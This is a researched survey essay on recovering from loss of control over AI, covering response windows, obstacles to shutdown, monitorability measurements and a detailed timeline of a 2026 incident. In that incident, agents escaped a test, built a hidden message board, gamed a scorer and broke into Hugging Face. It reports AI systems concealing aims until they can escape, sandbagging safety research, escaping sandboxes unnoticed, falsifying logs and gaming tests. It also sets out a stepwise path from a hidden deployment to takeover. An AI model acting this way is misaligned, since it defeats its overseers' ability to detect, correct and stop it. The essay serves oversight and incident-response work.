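# Recovering from loss of control over AI: how much time there would be, and what shutting systems down would cost

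## What loss of control means and what recovery would require

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that AI systems are acting outside human direction and people cannot readily bring them back under it. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry early in the history of computing. Most research on the subject concerns prevention, either by giving AI systems goals that match what people want (alignment) or by restricting and monitoring systems whose goals may not match. A much smaller literature, most of it from 2025 and 2026, covers what people could do after prevention has failed. That depends on whether they could stop a system before it was too late and whether they would accept the consequences of stopping it.

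### Extremely costly, or impossible

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems run "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control "is either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this phrase leaves unclear whether a case counts when regaining control would be very hard and very expensive but still possible. The 2026 report's definition includes such cases.

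*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its framework on whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If it is extremely costly, a response plan is worth having, because people can still contain the system, remove it and repair the damage. If it is impossible, a response plan is useless and only earlier work helps, such as fitting power plants with physical shutdown mechanisms that people operate by hand and no software can override. Work of this kind can make regaining control costly rather than impossible.

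Recovery from the same incident can also go from costly to impossible while people are still discussing it. The point of no return is the moment after which no available action would restore human control. It need not look dramatic. EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability* describes a race in which people rely on AI assistants to supervise other AI systems. If supervision falls too far behind, people lose the tools they needed to catch up, and the loss of control becomes stable. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2026), Oliver Sourbut, who modelled these risks at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes loss of control as a process that starts with a breach at one level of oversight and continues through a series of escalations. Even where an analyst can identify a final point of no return, earlier events led up to it.

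Other definitions include much less serious events. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, found uses of the term that range from the sudden breakout of a superhuman system to faults in products now on sale. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this wording would include an AI agent that cheats on a test.

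Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and object that most writers never define it. On this view, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, and one group can lose control while another keeps it. A hospital that cannot open its patient records because of a faulty system has lost control of something important, even if the developer can switch the system off in a minute. This is a fair objection to treating control as a yes-or-no matter, but the narrower definition still suits the study of recovery better because it covers only the cases where the system is hard to switch off.

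### Three degrees

Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control, based on severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

- **Deviation** causes some damage, and people can stop it easily. In one real case a coding system wiped a company's production database although its instructions forbade any changes.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and containing it is difficult and expensive but possible. In a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux named CyberChain Reaction, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually pull the affected systems offline, the AI resists removal, and recovery is slow.
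- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as an event can be. The example is human extinction.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviations and their other categories at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. They took the figure from a threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 for cyberattacks of national importance, and adjusted it for inflation. They do not count deviations as loss of control, though they say some may be "canaries in the coal mine". Such a deviation would be a warning incident, meaning a harmful or alarming event that people survive and that could prompt a stronger response.

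Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to see what researchers mean by loss of control. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions, and 12 of these had enough detail to support an estimate of economic damage. Eight of the 12 were bounded and four ended in extinction. The lowest estimate was about $30 billion. So when writers describe loss of control concretely, they mostly describe something that people survive and can end, though at a cost.

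Stix and colleagues had no separate data on persistence, so they used the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence. Their graph therefore cannot show a case in which one is high and the other is low. This weakness matters for recovery because a rogue copy, meaning a running or stored copy of a model that its developer does not control, might do little harm for months and still be very hard to remove.

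Their account of persistence is more useful than their measurement of it. They divide persistence into the difficulty of preventing further harmful actions by the AI system and the difficulty of interrupting the process it has already started. If an AI system had helped to release an engineered virus, switching it off would prevent it from doing more harm but would not stop the virus from spreading.

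### Adversarial and accidental cases

Gruetzemacher further divides the recoverable cases by cause. In adversarial cases, an AI system works against its overseers, for instance by hiding what it does or resisting shutdown. Accidental cases can happen without any system opposing people. AI systems may interact faster than people can follow, as trading programs do in a stock market flash crash, or compete automatically for electricity or money until they exhaust the supply. People may also depend on AI for so long that they lose the skills to manage without it, or can no longer agree to switch it off.

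The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly divides loss of control into active and passive kinds, and deals mainly with the active kind. The passive kind is over-reliance, so a runaway loop between trading agents fits neither category well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions a further possibility, that people may deliberately release a highly autonomous system. Responders would then have human opponents as well.

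The two kinds call for different responses. An accidental process tends to stop when people break the links between the systems involved. Gruetzemacher recommends doing this with circuit breakers, which are prearranged stops that trigger automatically at a set threshold and that operators can reset quickly. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. An adversary, however, can adapt to a stop and wait for the reset, so Gruetzemacher proposes an escalating series of deliberate measures, each of which stays in force until responders have verified that the threat is gone.

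Adversarial cases may also offer one especially good moment to act. Gruetzemacher calls it the "self-exfiltration window", when a capable system has just begun to operate independently but still depends on computers that people can identify, because it has not yet built up spare ones. No one knows how long this window would last. Responders might not know at first which kind of case they faced, and some cases would be both kinds.

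### The steps of a response

A full response has six steps:

1. **Notice.** Someone sees a sign of the harmful process.
2. **Verify.** Investigators establish that the sign is real. Otherwise they risk a false alarm, which is a shutdown, or an alert calling for one, when no harmful process was under way.
3. **Decide.** Someone with the authority to do so orders a stop.
4. **Contain.** Responders stop the process from acting or spreading further, without necessarily destroying it.
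5. **Eradicate.** They remove every copy of the contained system, so that services can safely come back on.
6. **Restore.** Operators bring back the services and repair what the incident and the response damaged.

People had to take such steps in a real incident in 2026, when agents belonging to OpenAI escaped. The sequence closely follows Gruetzemacher's, adding only a separate step for the decision. Gruetzemacher's in turn resembles standard guidance for computer security incidents from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The decision deserves its own step because, without such thresholds, people could delay acting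 on a confirmed alarm.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) contains a scale of warning levels from 0, where nobody has observed any indicator, to 5, where corrective measures no longer work. The middle levels track how widely worrying behaviour has appeared across laboratories and products. That could guide policy over months, but an engineer could not use it to decide whether to stop a particular process immediately.

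Safety engineers describe such a response as a control loop: people observe a process, interpret what they see, choose an action and carry it out. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) contains four questions for finding where such a loop can fail, and they apply readily to failed shutdowns. Managers may choose wrongly despite having accurate information, or because their information is late or false. They may give the right order, but no person or mechanism carries it out. Or the order may take effect as intended while the harmful process continues. Sourbut observes that a rogue copy is harder both to see, because it runs outside its developer's monitoring channels, and to act on.

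### The condition for recovery in time

The response window is the time between the first sign of a harmful process that people could notice and the point of no return. People recover in time only if the delays up to containment fit inside it:

*time to notice + time to verify + time to decide + time to contain < response window*

A process that gives no noticeable sign before the point of no return has no response window at all.

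AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, by Grace, Young and Hart (2024), illustrates the problem with the stopping distance of a car. This is the sum of the reaction distance, which the car covers before the driver brakes, and the braking distance, which it covers while slowing down. At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before braking, and so will hit an obstacle 40 metres ahead however good the brakes are. Noticing, verifying and deciding correspond to the reaction distance, and containing corresponds to the braking distance. If recovery is possible for only three days, an off switch that works in seconds is of little use to a company that needs a week to decide to press it.

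Unlike a car at constant speed, which gets no harder to brake while the driver hesitates, an AI system might become harder to contain during a delay. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may be ineffective if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. In an invented example, ten rogue copies exist, their number doubles every day, and responders can remove fifty a day. If the responders start at once, they finish within the day. If they start after three days, they face eighty copies that produce another eighty in the next day, and at fifty removals a day they never catch up. Although the copies have gained no new ability, the delay has put the case past the point of no return unless the responders find a faster method.

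AI Impacts concludes that events could move so fast that people have no meaningful part in them. It also lists objections, the most relevant being that AI is likely to speed up the detection of risks and the response to them as well. This seems right for noticing and verifying a problem, and perhaps for containing it. It is less obviously right for deciding to stop a system, so long as a person or committee has to authorise the stop. Circuit breakers remove that delay by settling the decision in advance, but a mistaken reading then triggers a shutdown. Gruetzemacher therefore considers them generally unsuitable for the most destructive measures, such as cutting off electricity.

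The condition leaves out eradication and restoration because they can take place after the deadline as long as containment holds. Both are still necessary. Gruetzemacher points out that lifting containment while the threat survives puts people back where they started. The longer these two steps take, the higher the shutdown cost, meaning the services, revenue, lives and competitive position lost by switching systems off. Officials who expect a shutdown to be ruinous are also likely to take longer to order one.

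### Six obstacles to unplugging a system

Officials at the UK Foreign Office asked Sourbut whether people could simply unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. He answered in *Can't we just unplug it?*, which names six properties that make any system hard to shut down. These properties can be grouped by how they affect a response.

| Main effect | Property | How it hinders a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
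| Shortens the time | Rapidity | The system gains power or influence faster than people can react. |
| Shortens the time | Imperceptibility | People fail to see its power, or its harmful ends, until late. |
| Limits reach | Robustness | It has no single point of failure, so people must find and stop many parts. |
| Limits reach | Expansionism | It copies itself or grows, so the number of targets keeps rising. |
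| Raises the price | Dependence | People and institutions can no longer do without it, and some will resist its removal. |
| Raises the price | Defence | Weapons, cyberattacks, propaganda or legal protection deter attempts to disable it. |

These categories overlap. A cyberattack on the responders both limits their reach and increases the harm from attempting a shutdown, and exponential growth often goes unnoticed at first and then becomes too fast for any response. Sourbut argues that enough of any one of the six properties could make a system very hard to unplug.

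He also expects them to arrive in a certain order. Developers have commercial reasons to make their products fast, reliable and widely used, so rapidity, robustness and dependence can arise without ill intent. He thinks imperceptibility, defence and expansionism are more likely to come later, from systems that understand their own situation, although human error or malice could produce them sooner. He thinks the earliest obstacle to a shutdown would be the harm it does to people who rely on the system, including those emotionally attached to it. If he is right, switching AI systems off will become painful for people some time before it becomes technically difficult.

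## Whether a harmful process would be noticed in time

The response window may be too short if an AI system hides what it is doing, so that the first noticeable sign comes late, or if events after that sign reach the point of no return before anyone can decide to act. Some writers think this is so likely that nobody should count on stopping a dangerous system once it has started. Others expect the first dangerous systems to be clumsy, so that people will see them fail while there is still time to respond.

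### Hiding until it is too late

The best-known argument that there would be no time to intervene comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that calls for a halt to superintelligence development. They summarise it in *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that people would retrain or switch off a system that revealed unwanted aims while it was weak. A system smarter than people would understand this, so it would behave well until it could escape. By the time its operators noticed an attempt, it might already have code running in an uncooperative state's data centre, or smaller copies of itself on stolen computers.

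The argument needs three premises:

1. **Long-term goals.** The system pursues something beyond its present task, and people would stop it if they knew.
2. **The ability to conceal.** It can hide this from its overseers, and from the tools they use to check on it, for as long as necessary.
3. **A fast rise in capability.** Systems pass quickly from being too weak to hide or win to being strong enough for both, so there are few clumsy attempts in between.

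Even with all three premises, hiding is not always the best plan. Suppose a system would succeed with probability *p* if it acted today and *q* if it acted in a year, and has probability *s* of lasting the year without being discovered or replaced. If replacement is as bad for its goals as a failed attempt, waiting is better when *s* × *q* is greater than *p*. As an invented example, let *p* be 1% and *q* be 60%. If the system has a 30% chance of lasting the year, waiting is better because it gives an 18% chance of success. But if the chance of lasting is only 1%, waiting gives a 0.6% chance of success, and the system does better to act at once, though badly prepared. Developers replace their models often, so a system with unwanted goals might have reason to hurry.

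It would have less reason if it could influence its successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, discusses evidence that a model OpenAI has released did worse work on safety research than it could have, without disclosing this. He points out that a misaligned system that sabotaged such research could ensure that the next system was misaligned too, even if the model involved was not dangerous in itself. The system's goals could then survive even if it were replaced.

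### Events faster than a decision

A harmful process can finish before anyone notices it just because it is fast, even if it conceals nothing and has no long-term goal. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which an OpenAI model broke into the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts without human help. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, so an attack of that length could start after staff went home and finish before they returned. However, the conditions favoured the model, because AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

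*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, links to OpenAI's account of an agent that made unauthorised contact with an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. The whole response took less than three hours, which is shorter than even the quickest of AISI's break-ins, and most of that time came after the problem was noticed. A break-in is also not usually a point of no return, since the owners of a breached network can still clean it.

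Slow events can escape notice too. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) expects loss of control to emerge gradually, as AI systems gain influence over social and economic decisions. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who co-wrote the institute's warning scheme, describes the most dangerous case as one in which people lose control so gradually that they do not notice until it is too late. People would have plenty of time to respond in that case, but no single event would prompt anyone to raise an alarm.

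### Why early systems might fail in plain sight

The opposing argument is that it is hard to take power from people, and hard for a system to know when it is ready to try. It would have to predict how governments would react and whether untried engineering would work, and it could not rehearse much of this without exposing itself. AI systems' abilities are also uneven, so one that was superb at breaking into computers might be a poor judge of politics. Very intelligent people can hold foolish beliefs and overrate their plans, and a highly capable AI system could make the same mistakes.

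If there are many such systems, the first one to act will probably be among the most overconfident. For example, 100 systems with hidden aims might each estimate how many months they need to prepare. If the true answer is 24 months, and their independent estimates are correct on average with a standard deviation of six months, the lowest will typically be roughly nine months, about two and a half standard deviations below the average. The first system to act would therefore have done well under half the necessary preparation, and its attempt would alert people to the other 99. With only three systems, the lowest estimate would average about 19 months, and an attempt at that point would be much more dangerous.

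This argument depends on the systems making different mistakes. Copies of one model share the same training and would probably make similar mistakes, so a million copies might provide only one independent estimate. The argument is strongest when several companies produce distinct models and replace them often, as they do now. It also assumes that at least one system is willing to act before it is nearly certain of success. If every system waited for that certainty, early failures would be rarer.

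The incidents of 2026 give the argument some support. In one of AISI's tests, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. Rein notes that recent incidents at several companies left extensive evidence in logs and in the agents' written reasoning. But the agents in these cases were mostly trying to succeed at tests and had little reason to hide from people for months, so their failure to hide is weak evidence about a system with long-term goals.

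In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenge the fast-rise premise in another way. They argue that AI systems could gain capability quickly without gaining power quickly, because people, organisations and institutions take time to change how they work. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Organisations are especially slow to hand over consequential decisions, and a system would normally have to prove reliable in less critical work first. Each extension of its role gives people another chance to discover faults. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that developers can work on throughout development and use.

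The two groups of optimists dispute different premises. Those who expect clumsy failures doubt that early systems can reliably conceal their aims and choose the right time to act. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more capable systems would quickly gain more power. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires both groups to be wrong about the system that matters most, even if they are right about many earlier ones.

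The argument from slow adoption is weakest inside AI companies, which are among the first to use their own models, so a harmful process could begin there before banks or hospitals adopt them. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI monitors, often built from a developer's own internal models, are now the main oversight of the agents working inside these companies.

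### What monitors can still catch

Researchers can partly measure how well a system can conceal its behaviour. A monitor is usually another AI model that reads an agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), or both. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch it.

Early in 2026 the evidence was fairly reassuring. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their chains of thought. A model with that limitation would struggle to keep a plan out of its written reasoning. But in May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews and warned that the foundations of oversight would probably erode without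 intervention.

By November OpenAI also expected models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up. It reached this conclusion in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which examined how well models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they do write. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, could give it more control over its written reasoning, as could training on text from other models. OpenAI calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability.

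AISI published its own results on 2 December. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected. The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 reports several of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

| What AISI measured | Earlier models | Recent models |
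|---|---|---|
| Hardest mathematics solved without written working, by the time a strong student would need | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempts to leave the weakest simulated sandbox that succeeded without an alarm | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2); 32% (a newer model with the codename DERWENT) |

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. The 45% figure leaves out the runs in which Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try to escape, which were 64% of the total, so the model escaped unnoticed in at most about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor had access only to the model's actions, not its reasoning. The monitor detected nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

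Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to. They still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words, and AISI had no figures on how often models do it in ordinary use. AISI concluded that monitoring is still useful, especially against behaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but saw no sign that the decline in monitoring's usefulness would reverse by itself.

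If a harmful process needs three risky actions, and each has a 45% chance of passing unnoticed, all three will pass unnoticed about 9% of the time. If the chance for each action is 15%, the figure is only about 0.3%. Monitors that miss many single actions can therefore still catch most longer processes, but this protection shrinks quickly as the miss rate rises. The calculation is also too favourable to the monitor, because it assumes that each miss is independent of the others. A monitor that has missed something once will probably miss the same thing again.

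Models may also behave differently when they are observed. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned that a monitor was present. Good behavior in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere than it seems.

A monitor also has to be running. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement about the July incident in which its agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI, the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. By comparison, OpenAI dealt with the agent that contacted a chatbot in three hours or less. The simplest way to lengthen the response window is therefore to run existing monitors everywhere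 that agents work.

Investigators who arrive later depend on the same records. Henry reports that METR found signs of falsified commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed more convincing ones. He would like investigators to also read a model's internal computations, because that evidence does not depend on what the model writes, but he acknowledges that the tools for this are still at an early stage. Rein recommends that companies treat everything an agent produces as untrusted, and protect the systems that record and display it as they would any other critical security system.

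### Warnings, and whether people act on them

Whether there will be warning incidents and whether anyone will respond to them adequately are separate questions, though people often discuss them as one. Someone might put the chance of a clear warning at 80% and the chance of an adequate response to it at 25%. The chance of getting both is then only 20%, and better preparation would help more than further argument about whether a warning is coming.

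In *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Maybe". They think a superintelligence would give no warning, so any disaster that people survive would almost certainly come from a much weaker system. Their view is closer to their opponents' than it first appears, since both sides allow that clumsy systems may cause visible harm. The two sides disagree about what people would learn from that harm.

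Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to learn the wrong lesson, or none, from early AI incidents. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might argue that the world needed better AI sooner to defend against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. Each escape attempt may be only slightly more competent than the last, and so never become news. They compare this failure to learn with the response to COVID-19. Governments largely allowed research on making viruses more dangerous to continue, even though experts could not rule out a laboratory leak as the pandemic's cause.

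They also give an example of a warning that worked. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable causes because they understood every component of the spacecraft. AI developers do not understand their models this well, so they may see a failure but be unable to find its cause. But an organisation can often contain a problem it cannot fully explain. The COVID-19 comparison is better evidence about whether governments would forbid a risky activity than about whether a company would stop a particular system.

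Responses to the 2026 incidents have been mixed. After agents in one of its cybersecurity tests took action against real people, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, added real-time monitoring and redesigned its evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It reported the incident in August and was able to resume most testing around the start of October. The disruption was modest, and AISI controlled both the tests and the decision to stop them.

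The industry responded to the OpenAI incident partly by forming a new alliance, launched by the chipmaker Nvidia. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that more than 40 companies and other organisations pledged to share open tools for securing software and agents, and describes the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort. Better defences may well shorten the time people need to notice an attack, but the pledge does not commit anyone to stopping a system.

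*What Makes a Warning Shot?* also raises the question of why the OpenAI incident seemed to shift the mood in AI policy when earlier warnings had not, even though little about it was new. If it did, people's response to an event depends on more than its severity. It may also depend on who is harmed, how easy the story is to tell, and whether officials already have a plan.

The warning levels of the Institute for Security and Technology are an attempt to decide in advance what should count. The institute tracks seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. These are the levels above 0:

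| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Indicators in research or controlled tests only |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in products, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in products, with a consistent pattern across different uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
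| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, with harm at scale and few options for containment |

Ritika Verma, who co-wrote the scheme, explains in the Q&A that the distinction between levels 3 and 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. They can at level 3, but by level 4 they may be starting to lose that ability, and the system may already be working against its safety mechanisms. A response would therefore have to begin at level 3 to be reasonably sure of success.

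The OpenAI incident is hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but it also involved several indicators at once, attempts at concealment and harm to an outside company, which all belong to level 4. People ended it, which suggests level 3 or below by Verma's criterion. Officials could therefore cite level 1 to justify waiting or level 4 to justify acting. The scale would be a better guide to action if it rated an incident's setting, severity and reversibility separately.

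### A clear warning that may not come again

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who co-wrote the joint METR and Redwood Research investigation, argued in late August 2026 that the OpenAI incident might be the last clear warning before it is too late. She explained her reasons in more detail in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. The agents were unusual because they could carry out long, sophisticated projects together, but they tried to fool an automated scorer and seemed uninterested in hiding from people. Later agents will probably pay more attention to people, for instance because companies train them on human judgements of their work.

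Later incidents might also have no outside victim. The break-in at Hugging Face drew attention partly because it harmed another company, although the agents did not particularly need to attack it. Cotra is more worried by a hidden deployment, meaning agents that run on a company's own computers without its knowledge. Her path from there to a takeover has several steps:

1. Agents establish a hidden deployment inside an AI company.
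2. They compromise the security and monitoring systems that could reveal it.
3. The company continues to supply computing power and to develop better models, which the agents draw into the deployment and try to make loyal to it.
4. The company hands more and more of its work to these models, until the hidden group effectively controls the company and its future systems.
5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those systems, which puts military power within the group's reach.

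In August, Cotra thought leading agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. This was not a forecast of a takeover in that time. She also judged that the July incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full takeover.

Unlike in a dramatic escape, the agents on her path need not copy themselves to outside computers, so the company keeps physical control of the machines for most of the process and could switch them off if it knew what was happening. People might have months to respond but could miss the chance because they would have no sign that they needed to act. Ordinary business decisions, such as giving the models more work, would bring the point of no return closer.

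One reply is that the agents have not yet shown that they can conceal their actions well, which is the ability this path most requires. Rein says current systems still seem "relatively bad at concealing" their misbehaviour. A hidden deployment would have to use computing power, store information and communicate for months, all of which leaves traces. The AISI results partly support this reply because monitors did best against complicated actions, but they also show concealment improving. And Cotra's own argument depends on today's agents being easy to catch, since that is her reason for calling this warning clear.

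Another reply is that warnings are unlikely to stop. There were several incidents with uncontrolled agents in 2026, at more than one organisation, and the argument from overconfident systems implies that there will be more. These are strong reasons to expect more warnings of some kind, but weaker reasons to expect one as clear as July's incident. When a company discovers that a model misbehaves, it may withdraw that model and train another by a slightly different method. Cotra points out that the new method may simply fail to reveal the problem. Over time, companies could remove the clumsy systems whose misbehaviour gives warning and keep those that misbehave unseen.

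For a similar reason, Cotra objects to OpenAI making the main model involved unavailable even to its own researchers. She thinks researchers should be able to run controlled experiments on it under much better security. Without such experiments, people will learn less than they could about how to recognise the next dangerous model.

Companies can also look for hidden deployments before any become apparent. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal use of AI and would detect a rogue deployment. METR has begun similar work, with its staff trying to get harmful actions past a company's monitors. Such tests can measure how much the monitors miss before an incident occurs, but only for the kinds of behaviour that the evaluators think to try.

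## How long the response took when OpenAI's agents escaped in 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, both companies published detailed timelines that show how long people took over each step of the response. People regained control before any point of no return, so we can't tell from the incident how long the response window was.

Most of the dates come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it applies to its products, so that the test would show everything the models could do. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some were probably impossible. The agents rarely gave up on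 these tasks, and many looked for ways to cheat.

### Four signs before the agents were stopped

The behaviour began in training, two months before the break-in. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on an internal server asking whether another agent had it. Agents used this server to download software. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the server became an unplanned message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server.

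OpenAI's staff had four chances to connect these events before they began to stop the agents on 19 July. The table shows how many days passed from each sign to 11 July, when the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face, and to 19 July.

| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did | Days to break-in | Days to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Testing and training continued | About 46 | About 54 |
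| 27 June | A security alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using the message board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | 14 | 22 |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the server | They rebuilt the server, and testing resumed on 7 July | 6 | 14 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had broken in | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected | Already over | 3 |

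From the first message on 12 May, the delay was 60 days to the break-in and 68 days to the stop.

The decision on 27 June is the clearest missed opportunity. Responders had correctly traced the monitoring tool's alert to the agents, but then decided to let the activity continue. Agents had taken administrator control of the server only the day before, and they kept it for another week. OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasons for the decision. Such a delay would be expected without clear emergency thresholds, which Somani and colleagues had found missing.

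Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats the late-May sighting and the June alert as warnings that OpenAI failed to act on. OpenAI largely agrees. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and it wrote in a summary published the same day that they "should have".

All three internal alerts came at a weekend. The one on Sunday 19 July arrived at about five in the morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Thin staffing may have slowed the response, although OpenAI does not give this as a reason.

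### Why the July repair failed

Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded the server and it stopped working. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC the next day and brought a rebuilt server online less than five and a half hours later. They had closed the weakness that gave agents administrator control and removed the login details that agents shared. Security tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

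Sources disagree on when the server was rebuilt. OpenAI's technical report says it was back online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, but the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the rebuild under 8 July, the same day the agents returned. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, worked from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference and listed the outage and the clean-up together under 4 July. The technical report's date is probably the most reliable, because the report gives exact times. If that date is right, the repair held for almost two days, but the tests were not running for most of that time. Once the agents were back at work, they needed about a day at most to get around the repair.

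The repair was too narrow, partly because the leaders responsible for it did not know about the message board, which others at OpenAI had seen, or why it mattered. They were fixing a security flaw in a server, but the larger problem was that a group of agents was sharing discoveries and looking for new flaws together. The rebuild happened to erase the board, but the agents soon found another way to communicate and another route to the internet.

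The model had not changed either. OpenAI had trained the main model involved, an internal research model built to be highly persistent, while the message board and the unintended internet access were available. It later found that severe forms of unauthorised communication had become more common during one of the training runs that produced this model. The responders cleaned the server and then let the same model use it again. In terms of the steps of a full response, they restored the service before they had identified what they needed to contain.

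### Eight days from break-in to detection

On 10 July an agent found login details for 14 Hugging Face accounts on the public internet and shared them on the message board. Agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and by 16:07 they were running their own commands there. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling a single server process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran commands on 41 servers in all and downloaded four private collections of code.

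METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, examined the agents' records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of their effort went into fooling the program that scored the test. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers. They hoped to find out more about the scorer at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of it made no such check.

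According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face detected the intrusion with AI tools that sort through security alerts. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July. The last action listed in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* took place at 14:14 UTC that day, about 58 hours after the agents first extracted secrets. The timeline starts on 9 July because it includes preparations on an outside computer, but OpenAI dates the break-in itself from 11 July.

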